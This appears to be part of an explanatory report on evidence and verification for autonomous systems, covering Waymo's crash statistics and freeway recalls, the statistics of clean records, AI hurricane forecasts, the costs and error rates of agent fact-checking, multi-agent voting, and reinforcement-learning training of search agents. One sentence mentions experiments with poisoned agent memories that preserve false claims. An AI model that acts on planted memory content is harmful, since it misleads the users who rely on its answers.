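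| | Waymo | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271 million, to June 2026 | About 50 million, 2021–2024 |
| Crashes counted | Any reported injury | Any that a person would probably report to the police |
| All cities | 82% fewer | 68% fewer |
| Phoenix | 71% fewer | 76% fewer |
| San Francisco | 90% fewer | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 65% fewer | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 84% fewer | 4% more |

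The city figures in the second column are uncertain, because the whole study found only 64 such crashes in driverless operation. For injury crashes alone, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction of 81%, almost the same as Waymo's figure. The two studies aren't fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports, but the IIHS researchers decided for themselves what to count.

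One objection critics raise in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) is that the average human driver may be distracted or have an old car. They say comparing Waymo with that driver mostly shows the value of modern equipment such as automatic braking. A study by Swiss Re and Waymo partly addresses this by comparing Waymo's cars with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims. The study doesn't show how they compare with a sober, attentive person in a new car. Jacobs notes in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* that a larger share of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, even though lidar and radar don't need daylight. This could be because taxis do more of their driving at night.

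Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that summary figures of this kind can understate the importance of unusual situations. Waymo's experience on freeways supports his objection.

### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo's comparison covers only ordinary streets, because its cars have driven relatively few freeway miles. The company opened freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* quotes co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana as saying that on freeways "the edge cases are different". A Waymo engineering director gave construction and police activity as examples.

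Both caused problems within a year. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), submitted to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, lists six events in Phoenix in April in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into active construction lanes. In CBS News's *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger whose car entered a construction zone that month said it sped up among the signs and lights.

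Waymo stopped freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and changed the software. The new version was supposed to recognise construction zones better, give them a higher priority and slow the car if it detected a possible one. Waymo resumed freeway trips on 25 June. Between 1 October and 6 November, it recorded eight more cases of cars in closed freeway lanes. On 6 November it tightened the limits on where its cars could go, but three more cases followed on 9 November.

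In another incident on 6 November, a Waymo car tried to get past a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across every lane to hold back the vehicles behind them. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls being confused on first encountering one, but slowing down anyway because a police car was swerving ahead with its lights on.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets the same day (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). The company says none of the closed-lane events caused a collision or an injury. It was still working on a permanent fix when it announced another recall on 20 November (The Straits Times, *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed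 freeway lanes, manual traffic control*).

This is consistent with the low crash rate on city streets. Waymo's cars have driven through millions of ordinary junctions but have encountered far fewer freeway closures, and crews can lay out cones and trucks in many ways. More ordinary driving would add little information about these closures.

More data might not be enough. Waymo reported that, in the May events, its software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Better examples should help with the first problem, but the second is a mistake in deciding what to do. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes a clearer example of the second problem, in which a Waymo car on a faster road could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable, slow down, and still not stop.

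The mistakes also came in clusters. Cars that run the same software have the same weaknesses, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next probably will too. Human drivers differ more from one another. But a company can correct a whole fleet quickly. Waymo installed its June update on every driverless car within two weeks.

### What a clean record can show

A record without accidents is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a system has the same chance p of an accident on each of n independent trials. The chance of no accidents is (1 − p)^n. The largest value of p that a clean record leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

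(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If a fleet had passed 300 closed freeway lanes without entering one, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, a fleet that met 200 closures a week would enter about two of them weekly. Because n counts closures, a hundred million miles without any add nothing to it.

The same formula gives the number of miles needed to show that driverless cars kill fewer people per mile than the national average. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles in 2022 and about 42,500 people died on the roads, which is 1.33 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with no deaths would have to drive 3 / 0.0000000133, or about 226 million miles, to get the upper bound below that rate, and each death would increase the miles required.

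| Deaths recorded | Upper bound on the expected number | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 226 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 357 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 473 million |
| 3 | 7.8 | 583 million |

Waymo has passed the first of these distances, but not without a fatal crash. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo was not at fault, but statistics for human drivers also include crashes in which the driver was not at fault, so a fair comparison has to count this one. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough to draw a conclusion about deaths.

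Even a much safer fleet could easily miss the target. A fleet with a true death rate 80% below the human one would average 0.6 deaths in 226 million miles, with a 45% chance of at least one. A fleet only 20% safer would need to drive about 4 billion miles to have a 50% chance of proving it. Waymo drove about 175 million miles in the year to June 2026. At that pace, 4 billion miles would take more than 20 years, though its fleet is growing.

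These distances are rough. The national rate includes freeways and country roads, so Waymo would need a local one. The rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A company that counts each of its own crashed cars must compare its rate with the second figure. The formula also holds only if p stays the same, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Pooling all the versions gives more miles, but a new version may have a fault that the old ones didn't.

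Simulation can give earlier evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal human crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because humans had caused all of these crashes, the set can't include mistakes that only software would make.

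### Forecasts that the weather checks

Forecasters can check a hurricane forecast within days. The US National Hurricane Center predicts a storm's position and wind speed at fixed times up to five days ahead. When each time arrives, forecasters can measure the distance between the predicted position and the real one, which they determine from satellites, radar, buoys and aircraft that fly into the storm. After the season, analysts review all the observations and publish a corrected track, because the first estimate of a storm's position can be wrong.

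The center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026), the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the DeepMind model with the center's official forecasts for the season up to 6 September. The model's errors in predicting the storms' paths were smaller, by up to 30% at five days, and its forecasts of their strength were about as accurate as the center's.

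Checking a model's forecasts against what storms later did provides stronger evidence than a benchmark score in one respect, because nobody knew the answers when the model made its predictions. But successive forecasts for one storm tend to share the same error, so the number of storms matters more than the number of forecasts, and a single season has few storms. An average can also hide a large error on an unusual storm. The check always comes too late to help with the storm being forecast, so officials deciding whether to evacuate a town must rely on the model's past record.

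### Robots that must move to see

Forecasters can observe a hurricane without changing its path, but a robot often has to move something to see what it needs. If a spanner is in one of two closed drawers, the robot can find out which by opening either one, but not by looking at the closed drawers for longer. A good next observation is one whose result would differ between the possibilities, which is the same test that separates verification from gathering. Moving things can also do damage, since a robot that pushes a box aside to see behind it may knock over the part it was looking for.

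Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. The result is impressive because this was real factory work, but a production line is unusually orderly, with the same kinds of parts arriving in planned places. A 4% failure rate would still mean about 40 mistakes per thousand attempts, which someone would have to notice.

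General-purpose language models do less well. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), Artificial Analysis tested such models on ten tasks in which they controlled a simulated humanoid. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes. The 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points, and may be larger because attempts at the same task tend to fail for the same reason.

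The 96% and the 61% come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure how much better a specialised robot model is. Neither figure measures perception alone, because a robot can fail by not finding the object, by misjudging its distance, or by dropping it after seeing everything correctly. To separate errors in perception from errors in handling, a tester could give the robot the exact position of every object and measure how much its success rate rises.

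### What limits the collection of data

Even a large fleet collects data only in the places and conditions where it operates. None of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, so neither the cars' record nor the human drivers' record covers driving in snow. Objects can also block a car's sensors. In January 2026 a child near a school in Santa Monica stepped into the road between two stopped vehicles, and a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour braked but hit her, according to the NTSB, the federal accident investigator. She had minor injuries. More sensors on the same car would mostly have been blocked too, but a camera across the street might have had a clear view of her.

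Public data on driverless cars is incomplete because companies must report crashes but not how far their cars drive. Among American operators, only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every crash description by hand won't be practical as fleets grow.

When a self-driving car can't interpret its sensor data with confidence, it can request help from a person. Waymo's cars contact remote staff, who can see the camera images and advise. This works badly when many cars need help at once. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли* summarises a Fast Company investigation of a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 that disabled traffic lights. The cars had instructions for a dead traffic light, but many stopped anyway, and the support staff couldn't keep up. Cars stopped for two minutes or longer almost 1,600 times that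 day, and people had to move about 60 cars manually.

Machines also wear out. Lenses get dirty, and vibration can shift a sensor so that its old calibration no longer applies. Understanding AI examined 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes over several months, and the one most clearly the company's fault happened because a wheel came off. Wear can be hard to spot from inside the car, since a sensor that has slowly gone out of alignment still gives steady readings. Checking those readings against a different kind of sensor, or against a landmark whose position is known, can expose the problem.

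Safety concerns limit data collection most where data is scarcest. Waymo can't send empty cars into live construction zones to see how they behave, and California's ban also stops it from testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. It has continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, which is sensible. But when a specialist takes over early, the company can't be sure what the car would have done, so engineers have to simulate the rest of the episode.

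Cameras used to detect pedestrians also record people who never agreed to be filmed. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that police in San Francisco and Arizona had obtained warrants for video from driverless cars. Operators can blur faces, keep only the measurements they need or delete recordings after a short time. These steps protect bystanders' privacy, but they can also remove details that investigators later need, such as which way a pedestrian was looking before a crash.

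## What checking costs and how errors build up

Even when an agent can reach the right page, record or instrument, each check takes time and money and can itself be wrong. So the agent, or whoever pays for it, has to decide how much checking is worth doing.

### From one answer to a long run

The first row of the table assumes a short chat answer, with 500 input tokens and 500 output tokens, at GPT-6 Astra's launch price. The other rows are per-task averages from two studies published in October 2026. Kim and colleagues tested an agent that saves web pages as files. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) had agents answer questions about an archive of scanned financial records.

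| Task | Model | Turns | Tokens | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat answer | GPT-6 Astra | 1 | 1,000 | Under 1 | $0.03 |
| Web search questions | GPT-5.6 Luna | 26 | 1.2 million | – | $0.06 |
| Deep research tasks | GPT-5.6 Luna | 28 | 2.2 million | – | $0.10 |
| Scanned records | Claude Opus 5.5 | – | 2.5 million | 7 | $1.56 |
| Scanned records | GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 2.8 million | 13 | $0.62 |
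| Scanned records | Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4.3 million | 18 | $2.45 |

The agents used between 1,200 and 4,300 times as many tokens as the chat answer. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in coding, where agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code.

Most of those tokens come from extracts in search results, not from whole pages. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six agents on BrowseComp-Plus in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. The median run had 14 to 33 searches, depending on the agent, but opened only one to three documents. Search extracts filled 66% to 85% of the context.

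The total is so large because the model rereads its whole context at every step. If each of 30 steps adds 3,000 tokens, the final context is 90,000 tokens long, but the model has read 1.4 million tokens in total, since it reads 3,000 at the first step, 6,000 at the second and so on. This growth is roughly quadratic, so the model reads about four times as much in a run twice as long, though Bai and colleagues call the growth exponential.

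Providers reduce the cost by caching, which means storing text the model has already processed and charging less to reread it. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens for new input to GPT-6 Astra, $12.50 to store it and $1 to reread it. The 1.4 million tokens would cost about $14 without a cache and $2.40 with one. *VeriTrace* (2026) reports that a deep research agent cost $1.96 per query and estimates that caching would cut this to between $0.70 and $1.20.

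Time varies just as widely. On the medical tasks of *MedProbeBench* (2026), models with ordinary search took 35 to 114 seconds, while o4-mini Deep Research took about six minutes. Operating a computer takes even longer. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per task on the OSWorld 2.0 benchmark, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The price of a claim

Suppose that checking one claim means reading 40,000 tokens and writing 2,000. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens:

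reading: 40,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.40

writing: 2,000 × $50 / 1,000,000 = $0.10

One check costs $0.50, so checking a report with 200 claims costs $100. OpenAI charges less for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra ($8 and $40), which lowers the bill to $80. The same work would cost $20 with the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol ($2 and $10). OpenAI also halves its prices for work that can wait, but charges an extra fee for each search.

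The figure of 40,000 tokens is low for claims in research reports. The DeepFact checker that Huang and colleagues built read about 517,000 tokens and wrote 19,000 for each claim. At GPT-6 Astra's launch price, without caching, that would cost about $6.10 per claim, or more than $1,200 for 200 claims. Checking ten claims together reduced the cost from $1.16 to $0.21 per claim at GPT-4.1's prices, but accuracy fell from 83.4% to 76.3%. When Huang and colleagues gave another checker, GPT-Researcher, a larger search budget, its cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim and its accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%.

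Looking for mistakes in the record of a finished run takes less work. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), this took between 6,000 and 53,000 tokens per run, depending on the model and software. A checker that works only from the record can detect that an agent misquoted a page, but not that the page itself was wrong.

Human experts cost far more than any of these. They spent more than 400 hours on DeepFact's 944 claims, or about 25 minutes per claim, including the later rounds of review. The first round, before the experts switched to reviewing disagreements, took almost two thirds of the time spent on the test claims.

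### Twenty steps at 98%

An agent that is right 98% of the time at each step can still be wrong quite often by the end of a run. If a run has n steps, each with an error rate e, and the agent catches and corrects a share c of its errors, then:

chance of a correct result = (1 − e × (1 − c))^n

If an agent takes 20 steps, has a 2% error rate per step and corrects none of its errors, its chance of a correct result is 0.98^20, or 67%. If it corrects 80% of its errors, the error rate per step falls to 0.4% and the chance rises to 92%. At the lower error rate, the agent could take 100 steps before its chance fell back to 67%.

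This formula assumes that every uncorrected error ruins the result and that errors at different steps are independent. Many errors are harmless. A badly worded search, for example, usually wastes one step. If only a quarter of errors were fatal, the uncorrected run would succeed 90% of the time.

Errors also tend to cluster. Suppose an agent misreads the question in one run out of 50, gets every step of that run wrong and makes no other mistakes. It gets 98% of its steps right, as before, but now 98% of its runs succeed. Corrections are less useful here, because an agent that has misread the question will probably check its work against the same misreading. The 80% catch rate may hold for arithmetic slips but drop close to zero for misunderstandings.

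Long runs fail more often, but not necessarily because errors accumulate. Liu and colleagues found that wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. They think agents often search for longer because they haven't found the answer, so failure makes runs longer at least as much as the other way round.

### Where errors enter a research run

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) traces errors through whole runs instead of grading only the final report. Its benchmark, DeepHalluBench, contains 75 tasks on which two open-source agents had made many errors, and 25 questions that the researchers altered to have no answer. They tested six other agents, five of them commercial. Software divided each run into planned steps and individual claims, and compared the claims with what the agent had read.

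Between 22% and 32% of the claims failed this comparison, depending on the agent. Some claims had no support in anything the agent had retrieved (10% to 15% of all claims). Others cited a page that didn't support them, although another page the agent had retrieved did (7% to 21%). The researchers chose difficult tasks, so these rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

Zhan and colleagues describe a "domino effect", in which early errors lead to later ones, but their evidence is mixed. In the five agents whose planning they could see, only 0.2% to 1.8% of planned steps rested on an earlier false or unsupported claim. They also linked errors into chains when a later claim followed logically from an earlier one. In the runs by Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that began a chain came in the first third of the run.

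A figure just above 57% would be very weak evidence that the early steps are to blame, because the first error in a chain always comes before the others. If two errors fell at random points in a run, the earlier one would be in the first third 56% of the time. The pattern also wasn't universal, since more than 40% of the errors by Salesforce's open-source agent came in the last third. A simpler reason to check early claims first is that correcting an error at step 3 wastes less work than correcting it at step 18.

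The agents also used fewer of the passages from late searches, even when those passages were more relevant. The researchers then grouped similar passages. Among the most relevant groups, the agents ignored 84% of the small ones and 74% of the large ones. Preferring evidence that appears many times is risky when the pages aren't independent.

Gemini labeled none of the unanswerable questions as unanswerable. Salesforce's agent labeled 80% of them correctly, but it got none of the 25 answerable questions right. An agent can avoid false answers, and a checker can catch almost every error, by rejecting almost everything.

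### False alarms

Suppose a report has 200 claims, of which 10 are false. A checker catches 90% of false claims and clears 95% of true ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false claims | 9 | 1 |
| 190 true claims | 9.5 | 180.5 |

The checker is right about almost 95% of the claims, but only about half of the claims it flags are false. True claims far outnumber false ones, so wrongly flagging a small share of them produces about as many flags as catching most of the false ones.

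The flags still save a human reviewer a lot of time. At DeepFact's 25 minutes per claim, reviewing all 200 claims would take 83 hours, while reviewing the 18 or 19 flagged ones would take about 8. But one false claim remains among the 181 or so that the checker cleared, and a reviewer who also checked 20 of those at random would have only an 11% chance of finding it. Reviewers who see that half of the flags are wrong may start to dismiss the correct ones too, so the checker should show the evidence behind each flag.

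The same checker gives more or less trustworthy alarms depending on how many errors the report contains.

| False claims among 200 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 9.9 | 15% |
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 | 49% |
| 54 | 48.6 | 7.3 | 87% |

The last row matches the share of unsupported claims in DeepFact's test set, which was 27% without the planted errors. As agents make fewer errors in their reports, a larger share of the alarms will be false unless the checkers improve too.

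Real checkers do somewhat worse than the one in this example. The published figures for DeepFact's GPT-5 version imply that it catches about 80% of unsupported claims and clears 92% of supported ones. Given 200 claims, 10 of them false, it would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag about 15.

Checking only the flagged claims a second time would cost about $9, at $0.50 each. If the second checker in the first example were equally accurate and made independent errors, an average of about 8 correct alarms and 0.5 false ones would remain, but the checker would also wrongly clear one more false claim. A second check by the same model on the same pages would remove far fewer false alarms. Cheaper checks can also come first. In part of their validation, Zhan and colleagues had a small model decide the claims it was most confident about and sent the rest to a large one. This cut calls to the large model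 by about 40% without reducing accuracy.

### When another check is worth its cost

An agent should continue gathering information while the expected gain from it exceeds its cost:

expected gain = average value of the best decision after the check − value of the best decision now

For example, a workshop is deciding whether to order a machine part. It gains $1,000 if the part fits and loses $3,000 if it doesn't. The agent thinks there is a 90% chance that it fits, so ordering now is worth 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $3,000 = $600 on average. For $0.50, the agent can compare the part with the machine's drawings. This check catches 90% of parts that don't fit and clears 95% of those that do. If the workshop orders only when the check clears the part, the average value is:

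0.9 × 0.95 × $1,000 − 0.1 × 0.1 × $3,000 = $825

The check is worth $225, far more than it costs. Suppose it finds no problem with the part, which raises the chance of a fit to 98.8%. If a second check of the same quality then found a problem, the chance of a fit would still be 83%. Ordering is worthwhile above 75%, so the workshop would order whatever the second check found, and that check by itself is worth nothing.

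A third check changes the calculation, because two alarms in a row would lower the chance of a fit to 21% and the workshop would cancel. Running a second check, and a third only if the second raises an alarm, gains about $26 per order on average and costs about $0.53. An agent that considers only the next check would miss this gain and stop too soon. The extra checks are useful only if their errors are independent, which they would not be if all three checks read the same faulty drawing.

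*Cognitive Friction* (2026) tested a stopping rule of this kind with GPT-4.1 on 60 questions about a fictional set of documents. The agent gained 10 points for a right answer, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost some for each search. It used 63% as many searches as a version that always searched. The test was small, and it set the value of every answer and search in advance. In ordinary use, an agent has to guess these values, and Bai and colleagues found that models consistently underestimate even their own token use. The models' predictions correlated only weakly or moderately with the real figures (0.39 at best).

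### Stopping too late and too early

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested what agents do when a search tool stops working. They gave the agents questions that require two linked facts and replaced the search results with unrelated passages. When asked, the agents called 97% to 100% of these results useless. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they usually kept searching until they reached the limit of eight actions.

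Claude Haiku 4.5 reached that point on 284 questions and answered only one of them unaided. When the software made it answer, it got 114 right. Telling agents their budget mostly made the smaller ones answer on the last permitted action, and doubling the budget doubled how long they waited to answer. A rule in the surrounding software worked better. After five useless results, it allowed the agent only to answer, which raised every model's success when the source had failed.

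These answers came largely from stored knowledge, which was good enough because the questions were about older facts from Wikipedia. If an agent is asked about the state of a bridge this morning and its search tool fails, it should report that it couldn't check. The experiment is better evidence that agents don't act on their own judgement of the results than that they should answer from memory.

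Other studies have found agents stopping too early. In the simulated shops of *CAVEAT* (2026), the order of products could steer buyers towards a worse choice. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol bought an acceptable product from the first of 88 pages and never reached the best product. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier test, SeekBench, in which search agents answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes agents that wrote their reports after a single shallow pass, until an outside program prevented them from finishing so soon. In one run, the extra work didn't change the answer.

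These findings are compatible if agents tend to stop when they have something that looks like an answer. Such an agent will search a broken source for too long because nothing there looks like an answer, and will leave a shop too soon because the first page is full of plausible answers. *KARL* (2026) describes two exceptions. In one, GLM 4.5 Air had found the answer but kept verifying it until it had used all 200 steps. In the other, the KARL agent gave up after 13 searches when it needed to do some arithmetic with figures it already had.

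### What more searching buys

In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, the most accurate agent searched the least. GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0% with 33. Between 77% and 94% of the agents' searches found no new relevant document, and about half of the useful evidence they found in their first 25 searches came from the first five. Liu and colleagues estimate that a limit of 20 searches would preserve 86% to 92% of each agent's correct answers, assuming that stopping early didn't change those answers.

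Finding the right documents mattered much more than the number of searches. On 366 questions where some agents found a document containing the answer and others didn't, those that found one were right 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Repeating a failed search in slightly different words is therefore a poor use of money. But these results don't mean that agents should search less, because an agent may need a fifteenth search to answer a hard question, and comparing different models can't show how much that search helped.

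Bai and colleagues made a fairer comparison by running the same coding agent four times on each problem. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. The expensive runs more often reopened and re-edited the same files, which suggests that, in coding at least, a high cost is often a sign that the agent is stuck.

More thorough research can still be worth paying for. In *MedProbeBench*, the best models with ordinary search scored about 0.53 for $0.03 to $0.10 per task, while the best deep research agents scored 0.58 to 0.63 and cost more. That difference could matter for a medical guideline but would hardly matter for choosing a restaurant.

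### More agents, same mistakes

Ten copies of Claude Opus 5 made about a third fewer errors on BrowseComp than one copy with the same total token limit, but teams don't always use a budget so well. *PACE* (2026) gives a formula for the tokens that each agent has left to think with:

tokens per call = (total budget − overhead) / (agents × rounds of discussion)

The overhead includes each agent's instructions and the messages it has to reread. With a budget of 100,000 tokens and an overhead of 5,000 per agent, a single agent has 95,000 tokens to work with. Five agents use 25,000 tokens on overhead, and if they talk for three rounds, the remaining 75,000 are split across 15 calls, which leaves 5,000 tokens per call.

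*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) found that single agents did at least as well as teams when both had the same number of thinking tokens. The paper also gives a theoretical reason. If Y is the right answer, C is everything a single agent has in its context and M is a message written from C, then the message can't contain more information about the answer than the context did:

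I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality is correct, but it applies to a perfect reader, and real models overlook things in long contexts. It also assumes the team has no information the single agent lacks. Agents that search different parts of the web bring in new information, which may be why teams do better at searching than at reasoning about a fixed text.

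Adding agents helps less as the team grows. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little beyond five when one agent coordinated the others.

When agents share mistakes, adding more agents raises accuracy only up to a limit, however large the budget. Suppose each agent is right 80% of the time and the team takes a majority vote. If their errors are independent, three agents are right 90% of the time and nine are right 98%. Now suppose half of each agent's errors come from a misunderstanding that all the agents share. Three agents are then right 87% of the time and nine are right 90%, and no larger team can do better than 90%. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) similarly concludes that further progress depends on making agents' errors less alike or improving their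 communication, not simply on adding agents.

Agents built on the same model are prone to the same mistakes. They learned from the same text, lack the same facts and tend to interpret an ambiguous question in the same way. They often also receive the same instructions and use the same search engine. Agreement among ten such agents may therefore be little stronger evidence than one agent's answer, though a user may count it as ten separate opinions.

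Using different models helps, but less than it would if their failures were independent. In Liu and colleagues' results, GLM 5.1 failed on about 215 of the 830 questions, and Kimi K2.6 got 68 of those right. With independent failures, Kimi would have got about 149 right. Some questions are hard for every model, and both agents used the same search tool. Still, someone who always knew which model to believe would have been right on 82% of the questions, compared with 74% for GLM alone.

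Huang and colleagues had three checking agents review one another's verdicts. Review made the verdicts more accurate in every pairing, but it made little difference whether the stronger or the weaker agent did the reviewing. They conclude that a reviewer can only choose among the evidence already found, and that further improvement depends on checkers that find more evidence.

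## How data gathered by agents affects learning and capability growth

When an agent finishes a task, most of what it found disappears with its context. The model's weights haven't changed, so the next run starts with the same knowledge and tendencies. Developers can preserve some of the information by letting the agent save notes or by using records of its runs to train the model.

### Context, notes and weights

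The agent that checked whether a bridge was closed used the traffic feed and the camera image only for that check. If it saves the address of the road authority's closures page, a later run can go straight to it. If developers train the model on thousands of such runs, it may learn to check official sources before old news articles, even for cities it has never looked up.

Facts that change quickly are poor training material. If an agent saves a note that a bridge is closed until Friday, the note is wrong by Saturday, but the agent can delete it. A fact learned into the model's weights is much harder to find and remove. Good search habits stay useful for longer, so they are a better target for training.

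An agent's notes on its own reasoning can matter a great deal within a single run. *OpenWebRL* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to operate live websites from screenshots. A version that couldn't see its earlier reasoning scored 9 to 24 percentage points lower on three tests. Keeping two recent screenshots instead of one didn't help overall, so the agent's notes about earlier pages were more useful than another screenshot.

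It is harder to train an agent to write notes that it will use for weeks. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had an agent forecast the same event on several dates, either starting afresh each time or carrying a notebook forward. The training method scores each date separately, so the agent gets no credit for a note that improves a forecast three weeks later. The paper highlights results from the version without a notebook. Saved notes can also preserve a false claim, as the experiments with poisoned memories showed.

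### One training step for a search agent

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights based on scored attempts. *DeepResearcher* (Zheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025) was an early application of it to an agent that searched the live web. The team started with a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and assembled 80,000 questions. They removed questions whose answers change over time and those the model answered correctly in any of ten closed-book attempts.

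In each round, the model makes 16 separate attempts at each of 256 questions. The attempts differ because the model chooses its words partly at random. It might search for a film's title in one attempt and for its director in another, and it can make up to ten tool calls in each attempt before answering.

Software then scores each answer. An answer in the wrong format gets −1, and any other answer gets between 0 and 1, depending on how well its words match the reference answer. If the reference answer is "Plastic Man", that exact answer scores 1 and "the hero Plastic Man" scores 0.67.

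Next, the software compares each score with the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts score 1 and the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If 15 attempts had been correct, each correct one would have an advantage of only 0.26. The model therefore learns most from a success that was unusual for that question.

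Finally, the update makes the choices in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely, with a limit on how far the weights can move at once. Every choice in an attempt gets the same credit, so a pointless search in a successful attempt also becomes more likely. But pointless searches should also appear in failed attempts, so over many attempts the increases and decreases mostly cancel out.

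Zheng and colleagues update the model only on text it wrote, excluding the pages it read, so it doesn't practise reproducing those pages. This kind of training mainly teaches an agent how to search, and probably adds few of the facts it found to its stored knowledge.

### Gains on the web

During training, DeepResearcher's average score rose from 0.375 to about 0.55. The trained agent beat a prompted agent with the same web access by 7 to 29 percentage points on all seven question sets. Zheng and colleagues conclude that training on the live web is a fundamental requirement for good research agents, but their evidence for this is weak. They cite a 7.2-point lead over an agent trained on Wikipedia searches, which amounts to nine answers on a 125-question test.

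Yang and colleagues built the strongest 2026 successor that works on live websites. The agent clicks, types and scrolls to complete tasks such as finding a product that meets several conditions. The researchers first trained a model with 4 billion weights to imitate 412 successful runs by a much larger model. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on about 54,000 of its own attempts at some 2,200 tasks. Its average success rate on three tests rose from 39.3% to 52.0% after imitation and to 68.4% after reinforcement learning, compared with 62.3% for the larger model.

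Training an agent on a stored copy of the web can work at least as well as training it on the live web. In *LiteResearcher*, Qu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an agent entirely on about 32 million stored pages. They deleted the page each question came from, so the agent had to find the answer elsewhere. The agent made 73.2 million tool calls, which they estimate would have cost $59,000 to $243,000 on commercial services. When tested on the live web, it scored 71.3% on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants. A similar-sized agent trained on the live web scored 63.9%. The two projects differed in other ways, but the result makes it hard to argue that live training is essential.

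| Agent | Test | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepResearcher, 2025 | Average score during training | 0.375 | – | About 0.55 |
| OpenWebRL-4B, June 2026 | Three tests on live websites | 39.3% | 52.0% | 68.4% |
| LiteResearcher-4B, April 2026 | GAIA | 28.2% | 55.6% | 71.3% |
| LexiHorizon-9B, October 2026 | xbench-DeepSearch | 51.1% | – | 59.8% |

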